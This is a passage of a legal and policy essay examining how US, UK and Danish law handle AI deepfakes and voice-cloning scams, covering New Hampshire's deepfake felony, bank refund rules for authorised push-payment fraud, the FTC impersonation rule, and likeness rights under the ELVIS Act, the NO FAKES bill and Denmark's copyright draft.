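Prosecutors without a suitable offence may have to use one that protects someone other than the person impersonated. In Maryland, a high school athletics director, Dazhon Darien, faced charges including theft and stalking after he allegedly used AI to make a racist and antisemitic recording in his principal's voice. Associated Press' *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail* (2025) reports that he took a plea deal on a single misdemeanor, disrupting school operations, without directly admitting guilt. That offence, as named, concerns the school rather than the principal.

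The New Hampshire General Court created an offence that centres on the person imitated, but it took effect on 1 January 2025, too late to apply to the Biden calls. *New Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)* placed the offence in the fraud chapter of the criminal code, where it now appears under the heading of identity fraud. Under the current text, *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, a person commits a class B felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if he knowingly creates, distributes or presents a deepfake of an identifiable individual for one of several purposes.

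The legislators took their list of purposes from several other wrongs, as the table shows. Despite the title, the list does not include defrauding people, and the prosecution does not have to prove that anybody was deceived or lost money.

| Purpose in the statute | Where it comes from | What the older law usually also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing | No crime of its own | Not applicable |
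| Harassing | Harassment | Repeated, threatening or otherwise abusive contact |
| Entrapping | A defence for people whom the police induced to commit a crime | Inducement by a government agent |
| Defaming | Defamation | A false statement about the person, and some degree of fault |
| Extorting | Extortion | A threat, made to obtain money or some other benefit |
| Causing financial or reputational harm | Fraud and defamation, loosely | Actual loss or a false statement, depending on the wrong |

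"Entrapping" probably has its everyday sense of framing someone. The statute creates a further felony if the deepfake leads to the arrest of the person shown, and makes the offender liable for that person's legal costs. This provision is sensible, and no older category supplied it. The rest of the list resembles Minnesota's list of body parts, in that the drafters borrowed one component of each wrong and left out the others that limited it. Making a deepfake of someone to embarrass them becomes as serious a crime as making one to extort money from them.

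The definition of a deepfake causes a different problem. It covers media of a person whose face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" so that he appears, for example, to say something he never said. "Altered" implies that there was an original, as there is with a doctored video. But the software behind a cloned voice is trained on many recordings and generates a new one, and it may not have changed any particular recording. A defendant could therefore argue that nothing had been altered.

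He would probably lose that argument, because the text refers to an altered voice, which need not mean an altered recording. New Hampshire's criminal code also replaces the traditional rule that judges should read offences narrowly, directing them to follow the fair import of the terms. Two more words in the statute would have prevented the argument. New York's amended revenge porn law, for example, covers images "created or altered".

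The statute also defines artificial intelligence at length, but the definition matters only to an exemption for satire, parody, and recordings that depend substantially on a person's skill at impersonating somebody "without reliance on artificial intelligence". Someone who edits a recording by hand on a laptop to fake a confession can therefore commit the felony without using AI. A gifted mimic who fakes the same confession is exempt, even though the victim may lose a job either way. Under the older law of impersonation, the mimic was the typical offender.

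Even if this felony had been in force in time, it would have been an awkward charge against Kramer. The defendant's purpose must be to harm the identifiable person, and neither account of Kramer's motives fits. He said he wanted to warn the public, and the prosecution said he wanted to keep voters at home. Losing votes would have hurt Biden, but it is not obviously a financial or reputational harm. New Hampshire has a separate disclosure law for deceptive AI in political advertising, so the legislators may not have meant the felony to cover elections.

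### The officer's compliments

The first person charged with the felony was Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old from Gilford with a large online following for his motorcycle stunts. On 14 February 2025 he allegedly posted a video on Instagram and Facebook that came from the body camera of John Skehan, a police officer in Laconia. The caption began, "You think this cop will be my valentine?" (Laconia Daily Sun, 2025). The video shows a man, apparently Cole, on a bench at the police station. The officer asks why he had taken off up a hill towards Weirs Beach, then appears to say, "Jaxen, you are obviously the best at what you do," and that one of Cole's videos had him "dying laughing".

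A grand jury indicted Cole that September on two counts, alleging that he had digitally manipulated Skehan's voice to embarrass him, harass him or damage his reputation. Cole pleaded not guilty and rejected a plea offer. His lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun (2025) that the video was constitutionally protected satire or parody, and that the legislature had not intended the statute to apply to conduct like his. Martin reported his acquittal in September 2026 in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

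The general verdict does not show which element the prosecution failed to prove. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. That difficulty is real, but it probably does not explain this acquittal. The prosecution did not need to prove that AI was involved, only that somebody had digitally altered the officer's voice, and the police had the original footage to compare with the video. The doubt about the word "altered" should not have troubled the jury either, because the video was a doctored recording, which is the kind of content the definition describes best.

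Purpose and satire look like the weaker points in the case. Alexander Smeaton, the prosecutor, told The Laconia Daily Sun that Cole had humiliated and harassed an officer with deepfakes to win likes online. Getting likes is not one of the listed purposes. Cole could have wanted both to humiliate the officer and to get likes, but the defence had only to raise a reasonable doubt, and the lines invented for the officer were compliments. Like revenge porn laws that require an intent to harm, the statute depends on a motive that people who make fakes for an audience can plausibly deny.

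The satire exemption raises a harder question because the statute has no realism test. Minnesota's election law applies only to a fake that a reasonable person would believe, and that requirement would have given Cole's jury a definite question to decide. When a policeman breaks off an interview to announce that he is a fan, some viewers may see an obvious joke, and others may see an officer who should not be in the job. If the second group is large, Skehan had a real grievance even though the video was friendly.

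New Hampshire already had a milder offence for damaging someone's reputation. Its criminal defamation law makes it a misdemeanor to communicate something one knows to be false and knows will tend to expose a living person to "public hatred, contempt or ridicule". According to NHPR's *ACLU files federal lawsuit claiming NH's criminal defamation statute unconstitutional*, police in Exeter arrested Robert Frese under this law for an online comment calling one of their colleagues a "dirty cop", and later dropped the charge. He sued with the American Civil Liberties Union's help, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022. To convict Cole under it, prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew the praise would bring contempt or ridicule on Skehan. Under the felony charge, which carried a far heavier maximum sentence, they could instead prove a purpose to embarrass, but the jury still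 acquitted him.

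## Fraud law and payments the victim was tricked into making

In the first version of example B, a caller uses a clone of a young man's voice to persuade his mother to send money. Existing criminal fraud law covers this because the caller lied to get money. It makes no difference whether he used a forged letter, mimicry or software. In England, prosecutors would not have to prove that the mother believed him.

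But a conviction seldom brings the money back. The caller may be abroad, and his helpers usually empty the receiving account quickly. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the British payments regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money lost in claims that qualified for a refund. Under payment law, whether the mother or a bank bears the loss depends mainly on who gave the instruction to pay.

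### Authorised and unauthorised payments

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports one within two business days of learning of the theft generally loses no more than $50.

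These rules protect even customers who make mistakes. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer still counts as unauthorised if a caller pretends to be from the customer's bank, tricks her into reading out a confirmation code and then moves the money himself. A customer's negligence can't increase her share of the loss, so someone who writes her PIN on her debit card has the same protection as anyone else.

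The protection ends if the customer makes the transfer herself. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, a guide for bank staff, explains that a customer who pressed "send" authorised the payment "whether they were tricked or not". A mother who sends money after hearing a convincing imitation of her son's voice is therefore less protected than a woman whose card is stolen with the PIN written on it.

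There is a reasonable argument for treating the two cases differently. When a thief logs in, the bank has mistaken a stranger for its customer, and banks are better placed than customers to prevent that mistake. When the mother sends the money, the bank has identified her correctly and done what she asked. The law often lets deceived people recover from the deceiver but not from an innocent third party who relied on their instructions.

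That argument assumes the bank could not have been expected to stop the payment. But in both cases the bank may see an unusually large sum going to an account the customer has never paid before. The word "authorised" makes this easy to overlook because it suggests that she agreed to what happened, when she agreed only to help her son. It also focuses the dispute on her conduct, much as an expectation of privacy does in some revenge porn cases. Whether American law distorts the response to voice cloning depends largely on whether banks can prevent such payments, which Britain has been testing since 2024.

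American judges have traditionally treated wire transfers as outside the 1978 act, but New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has challenged that boundary by suing Citibank over online wire fraud. She argues that the act covers at least part of a wire that a consumer orders online. Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, reported that the appeal judges seemed responsive to the bank in April. The case was still undecided in May (Cozen O'Connor, *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

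The outcome matters because the act overrides contract terms that take away a consumer's rights. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers responsible, as far as the law permits, for transfers requested in their name "whether or not authorized", if the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. If the act covers online wires, that term cannot take away customers' protection under it. But a ruling for the state would not obviously help the mother, because she ordered the transfer herself.

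Another of James's lawsuits accuses the operator of Zelle, an instant payment network owned by large American banks, of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Individual customers have had less success. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* describes a man who accused Citibank of ignoring red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts. A federal judge threw out his case in June 2026.

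### Britain's refund duty

British banks call these cases authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer "pushes" the money to the scammer. Refunds used to depend mostly on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. This was a bigger change for receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing when scammers used their accounts. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and firms do not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The planned limit was £415,000, but Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator lowered it after parts of the banking industry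 raised concerns. More than 99% of eligible claims are below the £85,000 limit.

The duty covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and only for bank transfers within the UK. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most payments between a person's own accounts. A firm can also refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than ordinary negligence, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself.

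According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), firms repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Frontier Economics calculated a lower rate, 65%, because it also counted many losses that the duty doesn't cover. The comparable figure before the duty was 54%. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently.

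### One call under both sets of rules

Suppose the mother loses 4,000 dollars in the United States or 4,000 pounds in Britain, has no relevant vulnerability, and reports the fraud the next morning.

| What happens | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| She hears her son's voice and sends the money to a domestic account | The bank owes her nothing, so she loses $4,000 | She gets back at least £3,900, and each bank pays about half |
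| The caller poses as her bank, gets a code from her and sends the money himself | She gets back at least $3,950 | She gets back at least £3,965, unless she was grossly negligent |
| She hears her son's voice and sends the money abroad | She loses $4,000 | She loses £4,000 |

Under American law, the victim is $3,950 worse off because she made the payment herself. In Britain, who made the payment hardly matters, but where the money goes does, and the caller chooses the destination. If she had sent £100,000 to a domestic account, she could lose at least £15,000 because reimbursement is capped at £85,000, although some banks voluntarily pay more.

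The British duty applies whatever kind of lie the caller told, so it didn't need to be amended to cover cloned voices. For the same reason, the scheme's results don't show how many of the scams involved AI.

### Whether listeners can tell

The exception for gross negligence assumes that a careful customer could have noticed something wrong. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested whether listeners can notice a cloned voice in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from only two short recordings each, using ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden calls. They then ran two experiments with 604 people recruited online.

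In one experiment, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. The median participant answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone. When the clips came from two people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so participants were not just answering "same" to everything.

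The other experiment asked participants whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of participants did no better than chance on the clones. Earlier studies found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but they used less advanced software, and differences in design make the comparison rough. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), an overview of deepfake techniques, cites a test in which three seconds of audio produced an 85% match to the original speaker. Software has improved since these experiments, so listeners today probably do worse.

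A mother might do better than the participants because she knows her son's voice, while they were listening to strangers. But they were concentrating on the voices, and she is frightened, on the telephone and not expecting a fake. Barrington and colleagues also think that people outside a laboratory are more likely to be fooled. Farid co-founded a company that develops detection tools, so he has an interest in the conclusion that people need them. The first experiment is still persuasive because its participants, like the mother, had no reason to suspect software.

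It would therefore be unfair to call somebody careless for not recognising a cloned voice. Under the British exception, customers are expected to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to involve the police if necessary, but the exception does not list recognising an artificial voice among these duties.

Warnings make gross negligence harder to judge. If the bank's app asks the mother whether she knows the person she is paying, she may honestly think her son has already answered that question, and ignoring the message is hardly gross negligence. The case against her would be stronger if the app told her that criminals can copy a relative's voice and that she should ring her son on his usual number before paying, because she can follow that advice however good the clone is. Even then, the caller may claim that his phone is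 broken or that he is in a police cell, and a parent who panics has probably shown ordinary carelessness at most.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. The advice is sensible, but it is based on recordings, and a follow-up with 30 people gave it only provisional support.

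Banks disagree on what counts as enough care. Frontier Economics found that one bank had refused more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others had refused none. The share of claimants that banks identified as vulnerable also ranged from 2% to 38%. One bank may therefore find the mother grossly negligent when another would not.

### The Arup video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, all of them were fake. He went on to make 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

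Fraud law covers the scammers here too, and payment law leaves the loss with Arup because the employee who gave the instructions was entitled to give them. Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts, and Britain's refund duty would not cover a company of Arup's size. This seems fair because a large company, unlike a household, has a finance department that can require a second person to approve big payments or insist on a call back to a known number.

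The employee is harder to blame for this loss than the worker in the usual picture of such a fraud, who obeys an email he should have questioned. This employee did question the email, then trusted what looked and sounded like a meeting with colleagues, which would have been a good check a few years earlier. Employees commonly treat a manager's voice as proof of who is speaking, and his employer was responsible for putting in place the procedures that could have helped him.

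### Whether refunds make people careless

Banks have long argued that guaranteed refunds would make customers less careful and encourage false claims. Both concerns are plausible, since people may take fewer precautions when somebody else covers their losses, and a customer could send money to a friend and then claim to have been tricked.

So far there is little evidence that the policy has led to either carelessness or false claims. Firms refused 3% of claims for lack of care during the first 18 months, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026. They rejected 0.5% of claims by value as confirmed to be false. These figures may understate both problems, because banks told Frontier Economics that they often can't prove carelessness even when they suspect it, and some suspect that false claims have increased. When a bank can't prove its case, it has to pay, and the claim then looks genuine in the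 data. A survey in January 2025 provides stronger evidence on carelessness, since only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed. People are unlikely to become careless because of a guarantee they have never heard of, though this could change as more of them hear about it.

Frontier Economics estimates that losses were 21%, or £73 million, lower in the year after the duty began than in 2023. The duty applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the duty caused the fall is that firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%. Extreme figures tend to move back towards the average anyway, but firms also described specific changes. One said the new liability led its chief executive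 to review its fraud controls, after which it began to hold risky payments and improved its warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, replied that refunds were "not stopping fraud" and pointed to its own count, in which APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment and romance scams may take a year or more to realise what happened, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concern older payments. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and grouped its data by claim date, the two counts broadly matched. Nobody can yet tell whether the duty has helped with investment scams.

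Some of the fraud seems to have moved to international transfers, which the duty doesn't cover. Losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the duty's benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after the firms' extra costs. If the duty caused the whole rise in international fraud, and if scams that are slow to surface fell as much as the others, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. But that calculation compares 2025 with 2023, and fraud would probably have grown without the duty, partly because of AI.

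American banks also argued in the Citibank case that covering wires would lead to tighter limits, higher fees or the end of online wires, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). In Britain, some payments have become slower or more awkward, but Frontier Economics found limited evidence of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses in the first year. Total refund costs did not rise, because firms repaid a larger share of a smaller loss.

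The British results therefore weaken the assumption behind the American rule, because banks that had to pay for authorised fraud found ways to prevent some of it. They don't prove that banks should bear the whole cost. UK Finance complains that only banks reimburse victims even though most scams begin online or by telephone. Payment law concerns customers and payment firms, so it doesn't cover the telephone company that carried the call or the company whose software cloned the voice. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the scheme for December 2026.

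### Impersonating a business but not a son

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approached the same scams by regulating impersonation. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government body or business, or as someone who works for one. Such conduct was already illegal as a deceptive practice, but the rule makes it easier for the agency to seek civil penalties and compensation for victims.

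The Federal Trade Commission's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* covers a caller who pretends to be from the mother's bank, and its wording also fits a fake chief financial officer. It doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be her son. In the second version of example B, the caller does imitate a public official, but the rule also requires the impersonation to be material, meaning likely to affect someone's conduct regarding goods or services. False instructions about voting, for example, probably fail that test. The rule therefore doesn't clearly cover either version of example B.

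On the day it announced the final rule, the Federal Trade Commission proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI deepfakes. It also asked whether to prohibit companies from supplying products that they know, or have reason to know, are being used for impersonation. By the time of a hearing on 17 January 2025, the commission had set that question aside. The groups that asked to speak included technology trade associations, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the consumer advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center and Truth in Advertising.

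The extension to individuals had not become law by June 2026, when the rule in *Title 16* (2026) of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still covered only impersonation of government and businesses. The Federal Trade Commission's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings but does not include the agency's plans for it.

There is no good reason to ban impersonating a bank but not a son, since the mother loses the same money either way. But extending the ban to cover impersonating individuals would help her only if the FTC could find the caller and he still had the money. The provision that the FTC set aside would have applied to software companies, which are much easier to find.

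## A person's likeness treated as property

In the first version of example B, fraud law and payment law deal with the mother's money. They give no claim to her son, whose voice the caller cloned, because he lost no money. Legislators who want to give him a claim often treat his face and voice as things he owns. In a press release for a federal bill, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office quotes Senator Chris Coons promising to protect everyone from Tom Hanks to an eighth-grader against "someone stealing their voice or likeness".

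### Publicity and copyright

The American right of publicity gives a person control over commercial use of their name, face and voice. It grew out of a complaint about privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The next year the state passed a law that let people refuse such uses. In 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players, a federal appeals court held that a player could grant one company an exclusive right to his picture. The ruling protected the players' interest in being paid for the use of their pictures, while Roberson had wanted to stop the use of hers.

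Copyright protects original works, including photographs, and normally belongs to whoever took the picture. It doesn't protect a face or a voice as such.

Copyright and publicity law both appeal to legislators because they already provide for licences and damages, and copyright also provides for takedown notices. They have a further advantage in the United States, where Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law. Karen Hepp, a television news presenter, found that Facebook advertisers were using a security camera's picture of her to promote a dating service. She had no copyright in the picture because she had not taken it, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not block her publicity claim. Courts elsewhere have read the exception as covering only federal intellectual property law, so people who want to sue platforms have a reason to ask Congress for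 a federal right.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

A federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that Elvis Presley's right of publicity had ended with his death. But in 1984 Tennessee's legislators gave every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph and likeness that their heirs could inherit. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, extended this right to voices, whether recorded or simulated, from 1 July 2024.

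The owner can license or sell the right. It lasts for the person's life and ten years afterwards, and then until the heirs go two years without using it commercially.

The ELVIS Act also banned two kinds of conduct unrelated to advertising. One is making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person did not authorise it. The other is supplying software whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses or voices, which would include a dedicated nudification tool. But the 1984 law defined "likeness" as the use of a person's image for commercial purposes. If a court applies that definition to the new clauses, a man who posts a fake nude for fun has not used a likeness. The son in example B is better protected because the Act's new definition of "voice" does not require a commercial purpose.

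### The NO FAKES bill

The title of the federal bill, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, shows that its sponsors thought first of artists and entertainers. S&P Global (2026) describes the bill's supporters as a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The bill nevertheless protects everybody, and the right covers digital replicas. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* describes these as realistic computer-generated recreations of a specific person in material where the person did not appear, or where someone materially altered a real performance.

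Unlike Tennessee's law, the NO FAKES bill in Congress would not let people sell the right during their lifetime, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). Adults could license it in writing for up to ten years, with a description of the intended uses, and people under 18 for up to five. After death the right would pass to heirs for ten years. Heirs could then renew it in five-year steps by showing recent authorised public use, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary of the House version. The right would end no later than 70 years after death.

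The NO FAKES Act would make individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Platforms would have to take replicas down, and Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts their potential liability at up to $750,000 per work. The 2026 version of the bill adds a counter-notice like the one in copyright law, while the Take It Down Act's removal duty has none.

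The current NO FAKES Act is the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, and six days later it was added to the list of bills awaiting a full Senate vote. In late August, the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 still showed that as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

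### Denmark's copyright bill

Nine Danish parties agreed in June 2025 to protect people from deepfakes by amending the country's Copyright Act. The version the government sent to the European Commission, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, would prohibit making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. The protection would cover every natural person, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after their death. Performers and other artists would get a separate right over imitations of their performances.

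The draft applies the Copyright Act's rules on transfer and inheritance to artists but not to everyone else. Ordinary people can consent to imitations of themselves, but the general clause does not specify who can consent after they die. According to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's commentary, artists can claim compensation under copyright rules, while courts could order the removal of imitations under either the artists' right or the general one. Neither right would carry criminal penalties.

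The Danish government's main purpose was to make the imitations clearly illegal, because the European Union's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to deal with illegal content once they know about it. This adds less for sexual fakes, because Denmark's criminal code already punishes people who produce or share sexual material that improperly manipulates somebody's appearance.

The bill is late, as its first draft would have taken effect on 31 March 2026 and the next on 1 July. In February 2026 the Commission questioned the 50-year term and the liability of platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark*. The Commission also advised that labelling content as AI-generated should not affect whether the law protects the person imitated. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*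 (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect at the new year.

Stampe told the newspaper that somebody had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She found it deeply intrusive to see her body, her face and a photograph she had taken herself manipulated, even if the video ended with the word "satire". Her bill might not have helped her, because the draft exempts satire and parody unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. She expects the courts to find that line hard to draw. But she probably already had a copyright claim as the photographer, subject to copyright's own exception for parody.

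| | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, with a separate right for artists |
| Duration after death | 10 years, then while heirs use it commercially | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | 50 years |
| Can the owner sell it? | Yes | Not while alive | Artists can |
| Can the owner license it? | Yes | Yes, for up to 10 years | Anyone can consent to an imitation |
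| Can heirs inherit it? | Yes | Yes | Artists' heirs can; the general clause does not specify |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | No vote in the full Senate by late August | Introduced in October |

### Who took the holiday photograph

In example A, the woman's copyright claim depends on who took the holiday photograph. If she took it herself, the stranger copied and altered her work without permission, and she can demand the altered picture's removal regardless of his label. She doesn't have to prove that he meant to hurt her, that she expected privacy or that anyone believed the picture.

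If a woman's sister took the photograph used to make a fake nude of her, the copyright claim belongs to the sister. If a passer-by took it, the owner may be someone neither woman could find. The worst case is the closest to ordinary revenge porn: a former boyfriend took the photograph and later used software to make the nude image. He owns the copyright in the original, so she has no copyright claim against him. The injury is the same in each case, but the claim depends on who took the photograph, so copyright distorts the response on any plausible account of the harm.

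Copyright will also fit less well as the software improves. Older tools kept most of the original photograph and changed the clothes. Newer generators can learn a face from several pictures and put it into a scene that resembles none of them, and copyright does not protect a face. When someone swaps a woman's face into a pornographic film, the company that made the film has a better copyright claim than she does.

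The newer likeness rights avoid this problem because they belong to the person shown. The NO FAKES bill seems to cover the stranger's picture no matter who took the original photo. The Danish bill would too, provided the imitation is realistic and not mainly satire. If Denmark follows the Commission's advice, labeling the picture should not protect the stranger. Under the traditional right of publicity, the person shown would lose because the stranger was not selling anything.

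### Copyright notices against intimate images

Victims used copyright against intimate images long before anyone proposed these bills. In 2014 the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski recommended copyright notices as the quickest remedy for revenge porn. She relied on a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative in which about 80% of the images were selfies, so most of those victims owned the copyright. The $6.4 million judgment over real intimate images included $450,000 for copyright infringement.

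Victims have also used copyright complaints against deepfakes. In March 2024 WIRED found that Google had received more than 13,000 complaints about a dozen popular deepfake sites, and had removed links from its search results in response to most of them. Many of the complaints came from women who make videos for a living, and who therefore tend to own their footage and know how to file one.

The best evidence that the legal category matters comes from an experiment that Li Qiwei and colleagues published in 2024. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X and reported half as copyright infringement and half under the platform's own policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within about a day. Three weeks later it had removed none of the others. The experiment was small, covered one platform, and predated the Take It Down Act's removal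 duty by two years. But both groups contained the same kind of image, and the most likely reason for the difference is that X could have lost its legal protection if it had ignored a copyright notice.

To use the procedure, however, a victim has to give her name and contact details, which the platform may pass on to the man who posted the picture. She also has to declare, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner, so a woman whose friend took the photograph needs her friend's permission. Suing normally requires registering the copyright with the US Copyright Office, and in 2015 one woman told CNN that this had meant sending the government the pictures she was trying to suppress.

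### Selling a face

Many critics think the whole approach is mistaken. In October 2025 a question to the Danish culture minister, published in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz's objection that Denmark's plan was the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Copyright exists to support the sharing of creative work through licences and payment, but the Danish government wanted to stop people from sharing deepfakes.

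When the law treats a person's likeness as property, it tends to measure the injury by what the thing taken would have sold for. Ordinary copyright damages depend on lost licence fees and the infringer's profits, and for a private holiday snapshot both are usually zero. American law offers fixed damages instead, but generally only to owners who registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publishing it, and few people register their holiday photos.

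The rules on inheritance show the same bias. Under Tennessee's law and the House version of NO FAKES, heirs keep control beyond the first ten years only if they go on using the likeness, commercially or in public. A film star's estate can easily do that, but if Coons's eighth-grader died, her parents would lose the right to object to replicas of her once the ten years ended, because they had not used her likeness. If the law is meant to protect her dignity or their grief, it should not make protection depend on such use.

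If a likeness is property, a person can also lose it. After a civil court found O. J. Simpson liable for the death of Ron Goldman, Goldman's father asked a California judge to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to him as part payment. The judge refused in 2006, but the request made sense if a likeness is an asset like a house. The more common danger is losing it by contract. An unknown singer in Tennessee can permanently sign away her voice in exchange for a first recording deal. The NO FAKES sponsors evidently saw this danger, since they barred outright sales during a person's life, and the House version requires a court to approve a minor's licence. But a ten-year licence can still cover most of a young performer's career.

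Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that NO FAKES would add a layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The objection has some merit, because a broad property right also covers harmless uses and gives platforms a reason to remove them. But the fake nude in example A is surely one of the real harms, and the bill seems to cover it.

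Defenders of property can fairly reply that ownership binds everyone. The stranger in example A never promised the woman anything and may have meant her no harm, but if she owns her likeness, she has to prove only that the stranger used it without permission. The experiment on X suggests that platforms take such claims seriously.

That reply justifies a right that binds strangers, but such a right need not be sellable. Everyone has a duty not to hit other people, for example, and nobody can sell their protection under that duty to someone else. Germany has applied the same idea to pictures since 1907, after photographers broke into Bismarck's house to photograph his corpse. Its law generally forbids distributing a person's portrait without their consent. For ten years after the person's death, the relatives' consent is required instead, and they do not have to sell anything to keep that right.

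Denmark could probably have protected people's likenesses without treating them as property and still been able to regulate platforms, because the Digital Services Act applies to illegal content whichever law makes it illegal. In the United States, Section 230 shields websites from privacy claims over what users post, but not from intellectual property claims. As long as that is the case, treating a face as property is one of the few ways to let a person sue the website, although the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images without treating likeness as property.

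## Are the borrowed categories the cause?

Section 230 helps explain why some American legislators treat a face as property, and other borrowing may have similar outside causes. If so, critics could be blaming the borrowed categories for failures they did not cause.

The claim that these categories distort responses to AI-enabled harms has four premises:

1. Legal categories carry assumptions about the offender, the victim and the injury.
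2. Some AI-enabled harms do not match those assumptions.
3. Legislators, police and courts act on the assumptions anyway.
4. The results are worse than a rule fitted to the harm would have produced.

The evidence gets weaker as the list goes on.

### How far the premises hold

The statutes show that some legal categories carry many more assumptions than others. Revenge porn laws often assumed that the picture was real, that it had been shared in confidence and that it was spread out of spite. Criminal fraud assumes little more than a lie told for gain, so it applied easily to scams that use cloned voices.

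The mismatch is also real, but it varies from case to case. A fake nude made from a public photograph does not breach a confidence. Defamation law considers what a publisher knew or should have known, but nobody at OpenAI had read ChatGPT's sentence about Mark Walters before the journalist did. A robocall in a cloned voice, however, fits the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 well.

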